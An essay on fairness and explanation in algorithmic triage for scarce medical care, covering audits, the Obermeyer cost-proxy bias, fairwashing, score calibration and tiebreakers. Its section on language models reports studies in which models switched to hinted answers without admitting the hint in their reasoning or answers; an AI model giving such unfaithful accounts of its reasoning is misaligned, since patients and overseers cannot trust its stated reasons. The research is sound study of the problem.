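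Defenders of justification reply that the remedy is an audit, because the two thresholds become obvious once someone collects the bank's stated reasons and compares them. They think looking inside the model would be less useful, since a model's use of race does not prove that the lender is treating like cases differently. Where past injustice has left racial groups with different savings and investments, even a model that predicts repayment equally well for everyone may use race or a proxy for it. Explaining Sam's decision alone would not reveal the double standard either.

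The reply works against the bank because the auditor can look up a credit score. The hospital's stated reason is that E would gain 32 points, and that number comes from the model itself. Suppose the model underestimates every kidney patient's gain by five points. Without the error, E's gain would be 37 points and E would have the third bed. But the hospital's reasons would still be consistent across cases, so an auditor who compared them would find nothing wrong.

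To catch this, an auditor has to compare estimates with what happened to patients. With survival around 35 per cent, the auditor would need roughly 360 similar patients to clearly distinguish a five-point error from chance, and about 1,000 for a three-point error, which is as large as the gap between E and A. A single hospital may take years to treat that many similar patients, and even then it will have learned little about survival without a bed. Audits are worth doing, and hospitals should pool their records for them, but they will mostly help later patients and not E.

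### The case for an explainable model

Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, argue that opaque AI is procedurally unfair when it decides who gets scarce treatment. They are responding to the philosopher Alex John London, who argues that accuracy matters more than explainability in medicine, because doctors have long used drugs such as aspirin and lithium without knowing how they work. Rueda and colleagues agree that accuracy is vital for getting the most good out of scarce resources, but think a fair procedure must also be transparent, avoid bias and leave someone accountable, and that an opaque model endangers all three.

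Rueda and colleagues use the allocation of livers as their example. For two decades most countries gave priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting, using a formula based on three blood measurements. Neural networks can match donors and recipients more accurately, but no one could tell how much each fact counted in the models the paper discusses. Designers can leave out a patient's occupation, address, sex and ethnicity, but a combination of medical facts may still convey the same information. A patient who moves down the list, and may die as a result, then cannot find out whether an irrelevant fact was the reason.

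They worry less about opaque models that only set the order in which everyone is treated than about models that leave some people untreated. That is sensible for minor delays, but not for intensive care or transplants, where a patient can die waiting. They also concede that a hospital can partly make up for an opaque model by explaining why it adopted the model, what it did to prevent bias and which ethical criteria guide the allocation. This is quite close to what Babic and colleagues want.

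Many members of the public seem willing to trade some explainability for accuracy. Rueda and colleagues cite research in which people did so when the decision concerned scarce medical treatment. In another study, most members of two citizens' juries made the same choice for kidney transplants but valued explainability more in criminal justice. These people were not on a waiting list, and their preference for accuracy does not prove that the procedure is fair.

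Procedural fairness may not require an explanation of every calculation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes an argument that justice in health care has only ever required good reasons and opportunities to challenge decisions, and that patients often have both without an explainable tool. Hospitals can also test for the hidden influence of ethnicity without examining the model's internal workings, by checking whether its errors differ between ethnic groups.

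But an audit covers only what someone thought to check. The red sports car, which Babic and colleagues use against transparency, illustrates this. Anyone can see the penalty in a simple published formula and object to it, but nobody would think to check whether car owners were losing out in an opaque model.

### What E needs and what an auditor needs

The case for justification is strongest when E objects to the rule, because no description of the model, however accurate, could show that a hospital should rank patients by gain rather than urgency. The case for explanation is strongest when E accepts the rule but doubts the 32 points, or when the hospital has found an error and has to fix it. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a review of Singapore's rules on medical AI. They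 accept justifiability as a basis for patients' trust in a tool that nobody can explain, but note that explainability also helps with audits, challenges to decisions, error analysis and legal accountability.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Babic and colleagues favour simple models for critical decisions wherever these perform well enough, because a simple model needs no second method to approximate it. A hospital should therefore build the best simple model it can and estimate how many more people the opaque one would save. If the difference is near zero, the simple model is better. But if the opaque model would save several more people every hundred nights, as the gain rule does compared with ranking by urgency, giving it up for a clearer explanation would be hard to defend to the people who would die as a result.

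Whichever model it uses, the hospital should show E's daughter the facts it used about her parent, along with the justification. She is unlikely to need a SHAP chart. The hospital should also keep the version of the model, the inputs, the ranking and the name of whoever approved it, because, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out, nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded. Auditors need all of this and the ability to run the model themselves. If the supplier refuses them access, the hospital does not know whether a good reason decided the matter and cannot honestly assure E that one did.

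## Checking that the stated reason is the real one

A doctor can sincerely give E's daughter a reason that had little to do with the decision. The model may predict something other than what the rule names, or someone may have written the explanation after the decision. The hospital may also blame "the algorithm" for a choice that its own managers made. Four checks can expose these errors, although each can miss some of them. The hospital should first check what the model predicts, because a model that predicts the wrong thing can still pass the other three checks.

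### When "need" meant cost

American health systems use software to find patients with complex needs, then offer them extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one tool's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

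The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3 per cent of scores. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of the top group would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The tool was meant to predict health needs, but it was built to predict the cost of the next year's care. Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because Black patients got less care for the same illness. The tool predicted cost accurately, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, and it therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. An auditor who tested only how well it predicted cost would have passed it. Checking whether it used race as an input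 would not have revealed the problem either, because it did not.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same data and changed only the target.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
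| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Any of these could plausibly be used to measure who would benefit from extra care, yet the choice among them nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. Doctors did little to correct the original tool, although they made many of the final decisions. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2 per cent. E's hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor who signs off on a decision would catch a mistake like this.

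The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it tried training the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, and the bias fell by 84 per cent.

To run this check, E's hospital should write down the rule's aim in one sentence and ask the supplier exactly which recorded outcome the model predicts. It should then look for patients for whom that outcome does not match the aim. A model that predicts length of stay, or death despite treatment, does not measure the gain that the gain rule is meant to be based on. The mismatch may also be partial, as in the UK's liver score, which counts survival only up to five years.

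Rules written without software can fail the same check. *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* (Parker, Persad and Peek, 2022) argues that the committee advising the US government on COVID-19 vaccines broke its own principles. The committee had promised to maximise benefits and reduce health inequities, but at one stage it treated being 75 or older as the only sign of a high risk of death.

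Comparing the stated aim with the target the model was trained to predict can miss bias in the records themselves. If doctors used to withdraw life support early from severely disabled patients, the records will show that those patients died, and the model will treat disability as a sign of poor prognosis. The comparison wouldn't reveal this, because the aim and the target would both still be survival.

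### Explanations that persuade too well

Even if the model predicts the right thing, the hospital still has to explain how the model reached E's estimate. A common method is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. The usual test of a surrogate is how often it agrees with the original.

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) shows that an explanation can pass that test and still misstate the model's reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should and should not use. Nearly everyone wanted to exclude race and gender and to include past jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not jail terms or missed court dates, and a surrogate that cited jail terms and missed court dates but not race or gender. The surrogate agreed with the model 98.2 per cent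 of the time.

Next, 41 of the students saw either the model itself or one of three surrogates. Of those who saw the real model, 9.1 per cent would have trusted it enough to deploy it, against 88 per cent of those who saw the misleading surrogate. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

An explanation can hide a model's use of race by citing other facts that stand in for it, such as a postcode. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match all of a model's decisions while citing entirely different facts. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes software that automates this deception by generating many simple models that imitate an unfair one but look fairer. A dishonest organisation can then pick whichever it likes. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) cites research in which variants of the explanation methods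 LIME and SHAP also understated a model's unfairness. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the same risk for counterfactuals and notes that no detection method can eliminate fairwashing altogether.

The hospital could end up with the misleading surrogate by accident if it tested several explanations on patients and kept the one they found most reassuring.

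### What language models leave out

A hospital might instead ask a language model to read E's notes, recommend a priority and give its reasons. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Researchers test whether that reasoning is faithful by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

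In tests from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases where a hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

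The reasoning acknowledged the hint 79 per cent of the time when it came from an unauthorised look at the answer key, 54 per cent when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 36 per cent when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer. Medical records contain many hints like the last two. E's notes might include a consultant's remark that E is a poor candidate for intensive care, or a low priority score from the day before.

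E's daughter would probably see only the final answer, which is less likely to mention the hint than the reasoning is. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which analyses the same data, found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4 per cent of cases. The hospital should therefore keep the full reasoning on file as well as the answer.

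These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. A different method of judging Young's cases raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, partly because the hints were more explicit. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If so, the rates overstate the problem.

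*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) still gives reason for caution. It reports that when a model reached opposite conclusions on the same question, its step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar. GPT-4o was the only clear exception. In triage, nearly the same paragraph could therefore support giving the bed to A or to E. Newer models may do better or worse, but a hospital can run the hint test on whichever model it uses.

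### Changing the fact that the hospital cited

The hint test is a special case of the second check, which is to change one fact, rerun the decision and see whether the outcome changes.

Suppose that last winter the hospital told 200 patients that it had refused them mainly because of kidney failure. An auditor reruns each night's ranking with the refused patient's kidney results changed to healthy values. The auditor then restores the real results and reruns the rankings without a fact the hospital never mentioned, that the patient lives in a care home. The invented results are as follows.

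| | Deleting the care-home note wins the patient a bed | Deleting it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys win the patient a bed | 40 | 110 |
| Healthy kidneys change nothing | 30 | 20 |

The hospital's reason was correct for 110 patients. For 40 it was true but incomplete, because the care-home note was also decisive. For 30 it was wrong, because healthy kidneys would not have helped them, but removing the note would have. The hospital therefore left a decisive fact out of its explanation to 70 of the 200 patients (35 per cent).

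The other 20 need another check, because kidney failure and the care-home note may each have been enough to lose them the bed. If so, removing just one makes no difference, even though both were real reasons. The auditor should remove both together before deciding that the hospital was wrong.

The auditor should also record how far each change moves the estimate. E missed a bed by three points, so many small changes would have reversed the decision. A reversal alone therefore does not show that the changed fact was the main reason.

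This check finds only the influences someone thinks to test. If the auditor deletes the care-home note but leaves the home's address, the model may draw the same conclusion from the address. Changing a patient's recorded race would have revealed nothing about the cost algorithm, which never used race. Rerunning a model also can't show what the doctor who approved its ranking would have done, so the auditor has to look at the actual decisions too.

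### Comparing the reasons given to many patients

In the Bank Loan case, an auditor could expose the double standard by collecting the bank's stated reasons and comparing the thresholds. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) tested how well this works against an organisation that is trying to hide something.

Researchers used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, some of whom reoffended within two years. They set up several systems for labelling defendants as high or low risk, including one that ranked people by race and one that decided at random. For each decision, their software searched for a simple statistic to defend it, for example that people with a certain charge and number of past convictions reoffend less often than average. Each statistic cited at most two facts, never mentioned race, and passed a standard significance test on past records,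 and a defendant who looked it up would have found it correct.

The software could defend 88 per cent of the racist system's decisions and 83 per cent of the random ones. For 68 per cent of defendants, it could have defended either label. It tried every combination of facts and kept whichever suited the decision. A hospital with hundreds of facts about E could surely find a true statistic that counts against E and another that counts against A.

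Zhou and Joachims then pooled the reasons and calculated, for each one, what share of the people it described had received the same decision. The average was 61 per cent for the racist system and 67 per cent for COMPAS, the commercial tool whose predictions came with the data. Even a system with perfect foresight scored only 66 per cent, because any short reason will fit some people who received a different decision. Contradictions were therefore common in every system, and no obvious cut-off separated reasons given in bad faith from those that were merely simplified.

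Having the auditor propose a rival reason worked better. When Zhou and Joachims allowed the reasons to mention race, with up to three facts in each, the racist system's score rose from 62 to 92 per cent, while COMPAS's went from 67 to 69. An auditor who has the records and decisions can do this without the organisation's own explanations.

The gain rule makes the comparison easier because it leaves less room for interpretation. On any one night, the hospital should not have refused anyone with a higher estimated gain than someone it admitted. The auditor should list every exception, read the doctor's recorded reason, and check whether the exceptions mainly affect one group. Comparing patients from different nights would be misleading because the cut-off changes with the number of beds.

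This check will miss a mistake that is made consistently. The cost algorithm applied the same standard to everybody, and so would a model that subtracted five points from every kidney patient's gain.

### Who chose the rule

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine used a formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) reports that only seven of Stanford's more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training) made the list. Many residents were treating COVID-19 patients every day, while some senior doctors on the list had been working from home since March.

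When the residents protested, a manager, Tim Morrison, told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work" (quoted in BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020)). But the algorithm was a set of hand-written rules with no machine learning, and it worked as its designers had specified (Ross and Brodwin, *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020)).

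Those designers had given every employee a score between 0 and 3.48, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020). They gave extra weight to staff over 65 or under 25 and too little to exposure at work. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports an email in which a chief resident said that residents, who rotate between units, had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation. Ross and Brodwin thought the formula seemed designed to prevent deaths more than infections. That aim is defensible, but someone had to choose it. UCSF and Kaiser Permanente, two other Californian health systems, gave priority to staff who had the most contact with patients, according to GovTech's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*.

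Mary Leonard, who chaired Stanford's paediatrics department, gave a much better explanation than Morrison's. She wrote that most residents fell within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders had not realised age would keep almost all of them out of the first 5,000. Simulating the allocation with the actual 5,000 doses, rather than 10,000, would have exposed the problem in time.

Leaders may have known about the error. The chief residents wrote that Stanford had found it on the Tuesday and decided not to fix it before releasing the list two days later. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to discuss that claim with The Stanford Daily. He said the mistake was that staff had treated lists meant for review as final. Either way, a person made the decision that mattered. One neurology resident wrote in an email to NPR that "algorithms are made by people" and that people had reviewed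 the results several times.

The last check is therefore to name whoever chose the rule. E's hospital should record who picked the target variable, who set the weights, who tested the rule and at what level of shortage, and who approved it. It should give E's daughter the name of someone senior who can defend the rule and has the power to change it. Where a supplier chose the target, as the manufacturer of the cost algorithm did, the hospital should also name whoever on its own staff accepted that choice. Suppliers may resist. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) defends binding regulation to stop designers from escaping responsibility.

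Stanford corrected its mistake quickly. It dropped the formula, asked departments to list their highest-risk staff, and had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows by the following Monday. But the residents worked together, could see who got the doses, and knew how to organise. Refused patients have none of these advantages, so a hospital can't rely on them to find its errors.

Having a named person sign a decision doesn't guarantee that the rule behind it is good or truthfully described. The person who signed may have had little say in the choice, and a hospital can scapegoat a junior manager as easily as an algorithm. Stanford's leaders took "complete responsibility" on the day of the protest, but they did not tell the residents in their apology which choice had put them at the back of the queue.

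## Explaining a decision that rests on a probability

Suppose the hospital passes all four checks and a senior doctor is ready to defend the rule. When the doctor explains to E, who is awake, that about 35 of 100 patients like E would survive with a bed, E answers, "I could be one of the 35."

### What the forecast says about E

E is right, and the doctor should say so. The forecast describes a group of patients whose records are similar to E's by the model's measure. About 35 in 100 of them would live with a bed and about 3 without one, so beds would save 32. In A's group, beds would save 35 in 100. Nobody can tell which patients those would be in either group. If both estimates are exactly right and the two patients' fates are independent, there are four possible outcomes for the third bed.

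| Whose life the third bed could save | Nights in 100 |
|---|---|
| Only A's | 24 |
| Only E's | 21 |
| Either one's | 11 |
| Neither's | 44 |

If A gets the bed, then on 21 nights in 100 it makes no difference to A and E dies for lack of it. If E gets the bed, then on 24 nights in 100 it makes no difference to E and A dies for lack of it. The only reason to choose A is that difference of three nights in 100. A doctor who told E that a bed "wouldn't have helped" would be claiming to know something that nobody knows.

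Nobody can know from a forecast whether E will live, but a patient given a 90 per cent chance of survival is still much more likely to live than one given 35 per cent. The intensive care society of Australia and New Zealand warned in 2020 that severity scores "do not predict outcomes in individual patients" (quoted in *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions*), which is too strong if taken literally. The society's practical advice, that nobody should allocate treatment to individuals by a score alone, is easier to defend.

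### Which hundred patients

E may then ask who the other 99 are. E belongs to many groups, including people with kidney failure, people of E's age, and people who could climb stairs last week. Each group has its own survival rate, and statistics has no rule for choosing the correct one. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A narrower group resembles E more closely but contains fewer patients, which makes its survival rate less certain. A rate of 35 per cent has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points if it comes from 1,000 patients, and 15 if it comes from ten.

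The 4C Mortality Score, which British researchers built for COVID-19 in 2020, shows how much death rates in the same risk band can vary between groups of patients. *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19* reports that predicted and actual deaths were both 30.1 per cent among the British patients used to test the score. About 31 per cent of British patients in the "high risk" band died. For the same band, *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients* reports 27 per cent in Ontario. *External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score* reports 18 per cent at a Swiss hospital that had younger patients and used a modified version of the score.

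When patients were treated matters as well as where. *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality*, a Colombian study, found that the score overestimated deaths among higher-risk patients, perhaps because steroids and vaccines were introduced after the British data were collected. A doctor who quotes a figure to E should therefore be able to say where and when those hundred patients were treated.

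### What calibration leaves open

A model's forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about 35 of every 100 patients given a 35 per cent chance of survival do survive. Without calibration, the figure means very little. But if 40 per cent of all patients survive, a model that gives everybody 40 per cent is perfectly calibrated and useless for ranking them. Two calibrated models can also give E different figures. A model that ignores age might give E 35 per cent and one that includes it might give 25 per cent, and each figure can match the survival rate of the group it describes.

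Errors for different groups can also cancel out in the overall average. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest between 2020 and 2022. They selected the patients so that 90 per cent of admissions were COVID-19 cases, as in a severe surge. They built their formulas at 12 hospitals and tested them at the other ten, after adjusting the forecasts to the overall death rate there. The forecasts from SOFA alone were still badly wrong for particular groups.

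| Patients at the test hospitals | Deaths predicted from SOFA | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 13% | 5% |
| Over 80 | 14% | 31% |
| White | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| Black | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Hispanic | 13.2% | 8.9% |

A 30-year-old patient and an 85-year-old patient would have heard nearly the same number, and it would have been wrong for both. The figure for Hispanic patients is rough because it comes from only 58 people.

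### How well scores predicted COVID-19 deaths

A score used to rank patients also has to distinguish those who will die from those who will live. In the paired test described earlier, the original SOFA score identified the patient who died 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It usually did worse for patients with COVID-19.

Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, compared the SOFA score with age alone in 2,648 COVID-19 patients at five hospitals in the north-eastern United States. De Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, tested eight newer models and scores on data from 46,914 patients in 18 countries and found that the 4C score did best.

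| Score | Right patient picked out | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA, patients on life support | 54% | Hermsen and colleagues |
| SOFA plus age, same patients | 62% | Hermsen and colleagues |
| SOFA, all COVID-19 admissions | 68% | Sherak and colleagues |
| Age alone, same patients | 80% | Sherak and colleagues |
| 4C Mortality Score | 80% | de Jong and colleagues |

(The abstract by Hermsen and colleagues gives 66 per cent for SOFA plus age, which is the result from the hospitals where they built the formula.)

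Some results were better. SOFA reached 88 per cent in 320 patients at one Detroit hospital, according to *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction*. Timing explains some of the variation. In *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality*, the first score, which is the only one a triage team has, picked out the right patient 57 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the average over the whole stay.

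Many American guidelines treated a SOFA score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive. Sherak and colleagues found that 67 per cent of the COVID-19 patients at or above that score lived. SOFA had predicted survival much better than age did among intensive care patients before the pandemic, but that accuracy did not carry over to COVID-19.

The 4C score ranked patients better, but its percentages were unreliable. On average, 29 per cent fewer patients died than it predicted. De Jong and colleagues estimated that in a new place, actual deaths could plausibly range from a fifth of the predicted number to more than twice that number. A hospital could have used the score to rank patients, but it would have been wrong to tell any of them that their risk of dying was 35 in 100.

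### Errors by race, and the price of leaving out age

The largest study of race and triage tiers, *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021), examined 111,885 intensive care admissions of Black and white Americans from before COVID-19. In the top-priority tier of a system developed in Pennsylvania, 2.7 per cent of Black patients died, compared with 3.8 per cent of white patients. To equalise the odds of death, the researchers had to allow Black patients two extra SOFA points. By that measure, the system would have wrongly lowered the priority of 15.6 per cent of Black patients in a severe shortage and 2.3 per cent in a mild one.

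Other scores have a similar problem. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two other scores predicted too many deaths in every group and were notably inaccurate for Black and Hispanic patients. But Sherak and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white COVID-19 patients in how well SOFA worked.

The 2025 update also looks better on race. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, tested it on 64,015 patients at one Boston hospital and found that it separated survivors from non-survivors about equally well in every recorded racial group. It underestimated deaths among patients over 75 and among the 14 per cent of patients whose race was not recorded. The patients with no recorded race died at nearly twice the average rate, perhaps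 because many were too ill to answer questions.

A hospital therefore has to test its score on its own patients to find out whether the score is biased against Black patients.

Adding age would remove some of these errors. In the formula by Hermsen and colleagues, it brought predicted deaths closer to actual deaths for Black and Hispanic patients, who tended to be younger. *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care through Simulation* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) simulated a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients. Ranking by age saved about 29 more lives per thousand patients than a lottery, while New York's SOFA tiers saved 13 more. But many states removed age from their rules after guidance from federal civil rights officials, and there are good reasons not to rank people by age. A hospital that leaves age out should tell the public that it has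 accepted less accurate forecasts by doing so.

### How sure the hospital can be about a three-point lead

E's estimated gain is 32 points and A's is 35. Suppose the errors in these estimates are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. That is a modest allowance, because chance alone would produce an error of about that size if the hospital estimated E's gain from 100 similar patients with beds and 100 without.

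The error in the gap between A and E has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. A's three-point lead is 3 ÷ 7.1, or 0.42 standard deviations. About 34 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that distance on one side, so E has about a one in three chance of gaining more than A. The same calculation gives E's chance of gaining more than each of the others.

| Patient | Estimated lead over E | Chance that E would in fact gain more |
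|---|---|---|
| C | 13 points | 3% |
| D | 8 points | 13% |
| A | 3 points | 34% |
| B | −2 points | 61% |

The chance that E would gain more than A is probably higher than one in three. It rises to 42 per cent if the errors are 10 points. It also rises if patients' true gains do not vary much, because a high estimate is then partly luck. If true gains vary about as much as the errors do, the hospital should expect A's real lead to be 1.5 points, and the chance that E would gain more is 38 per cent.

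The calculation also doesn't cover bias. An error that raises both estimates equally doesn't change the ranking, but with a five-point error against kidney patients, as in the earlier example, E would have lost the bed.

The inputs to the probability are also less reliable than they look, because a patient's score can depend on which readings are used. In *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) calculated SOFA twice for 40,439 admissions of ventilated patients, using the earliest readings from the first day and then the worst. The score changed in 60 per cent of cases, and by at least two points in 19 per cent.

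So the doctor should tell E that A was the better bet, and that there was about one chance in three that E would have gained more. Leaving out that chance would make a narrow lead sound like a finding about E. The doctor also shouldn't say that the two were equal, because if the estimates are unbiased, A's lead is real on average, even though it is uncertain on any one night. But if true gains vary as little as the errors do, choosing between A and E by coin toss would lose only about 0.75 lives per hundred such nights, half the earlier figure.

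### Why refusals hide their own mistakes

If the hospital refuses E a bed and E dies, the death does very little to confirm the forecast, though it will seem to. The model predicted that E would probably die without a bed, so the death doesn't show whether E's chance of survival with one was 35 per cent or 60. The hospital will never find out, because it can't observe how a patient it refused would have done with treatment. If it later retrains the model on its own records without marking who was refused, the model will predict that patients like E die whether or not they get a bed.

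During COVID-19, researchers could test rationing rules on patients who had all received ventilators. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline During the Spring 2020*, applied New York's guideline to 674 patients from one hospital system at the height of the first wave, assuming only 250 ventilators were available. Over 15 days, about 164 people would have been refused a ventilator or had one removed. In reality, 44 per cent of those people survived, compared with 35 per cent of the patients who would have received the ventilators instead.

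The difference could just about be due to chance, but the guideline was supposed to produce a difference in the opposite direction. About 94 per cent of the losses were cases where a patient already on a ventilator would have had it withdrawn. The guideline was harshest on people who had been ventilated for a week or more and were not clearly improving, yet 61 per cent of the patients it selected on those grounds lived. If New York had used it, about 73 people who survived would probably have died, and their records would have shown high scores followed by deaths.

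Walsh and colleagues then divided the lowest-priority group more finely by current score. Only 25 per cent of the people who would have lost out under the revised rule actually survived, although the rule would have taken ventilators from about 24 more people. They tested the revision on the same patients, so it may work less well on others.

Wunsch and colleagues also found that many of the patients ranked lowest survived. Of those ranked lowest under New York's guideline, 39 per cent left hospital alive, compared with 56 per cent under a rival guideline. Both guidelines gave the lowest rank to only 1.6 per cent of admissions, so for many patients the choice of guideline would have decided whether they were refused.

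A hospital that has to ration beds can measure how much a bed helps by drawing lots between patients with similar estimates. The winners and losers then differ only by chance, so the hospital can compare their survival. According to *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025), a US National Academies report on vaccines made a similar point. Most hospitals would need to pool several years of draws.

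### Putting the number into words

People often misunderstand a bare percentage. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast meant. New York was the only city where a majority gave the forecasters' meaning, that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. In the four European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30 per cent of the time. E could similarly mistake "35 per cent" for a partial recovery. Stating which group the percentage refers to prevents this.

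The doctor should give both E's figure and A's out of 100, because changing the denominator can mislead people. In Yamagishi's *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), people rated a disease that kills 1,286 people in 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 in 100. Whether the doctor says "35 in 100" or "35 per cent" matters less. Woloshin and Schwartz (2011), in *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, gave nearly 3,000 American adults tables about drugs with the numbers in different formats, and those who saw percentages understood them slightly better than those who saw frequencies.

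Doctors may fear that E will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (Johnson and Slovic, 1995) found that some people took a range as a sign of honesty and others as a sign of incompetence.

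With errors of 5 points, E's gain lies between about 22 and 42 points and A's between 25 and 45. Those ranges show more clearly than 32 and 35 that the decision was close. But the people in these experiments were reading about the weather, drugs or the news, and none of them had just learned that someone else would get the bed. A person who has just learned that may hear a range as an admission that the hospital was guessing.

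### What people think should break a tie

Hospitals that treat small differences as ties need a way to break them. Of 26 American state guidelines in 2020, six used younger age as the first tiebreaker, five used first come, first served, and two used priority for health care or other key workers, according to *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*.

*Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols* (Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and Bouthillier, 2023) reviewed 20 public consultations from around the world, mostly online surveys. About half found support for giving younger patients priority, often because these patients had lived through fewer stages of life. Many people also wanted to favour health workers who had been exposed to the virus. Some would have taken criminal records or nationality into account, which a hospital should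 refuse to do however popular it is.

People disagreed about lotteries. One participant in an American consultation said that once patients were otherwise equal, "We should treat everyone equally at that point." A British participant said, "Lottery doesn't feel like a good system when it's people lives." In three of the studies, people preferred first come, first served, although others objected that it favours patients who can get to hospital quickly.

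Thomas and colleagues ran the largest experiment, with 15,380 people in 14 countries. Each read about a clinic with 500 vaccines for 1,000 nurses. Half read that the clinic would draw names, and the other half read that independent doctors would choose the nurses who would benefit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the doctors. It was higher for the doctors in every country, though agreement with the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India.

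This doesn't quite test a near-tie, because the doctors were supposed to be able to tell who would benefit more. Thomas and colleagues describe an earlier study of Dutch students that comes closer. The students imagined two patients and one bed. Most said the patients were equally deserving, but only 17 per cent chose to toss a coin, and the rest picked a patient. Thirty-six per cent thought a coin toss would be fair. A hospital that draws lots should expect to have to explain why it did not choose a patient itself.

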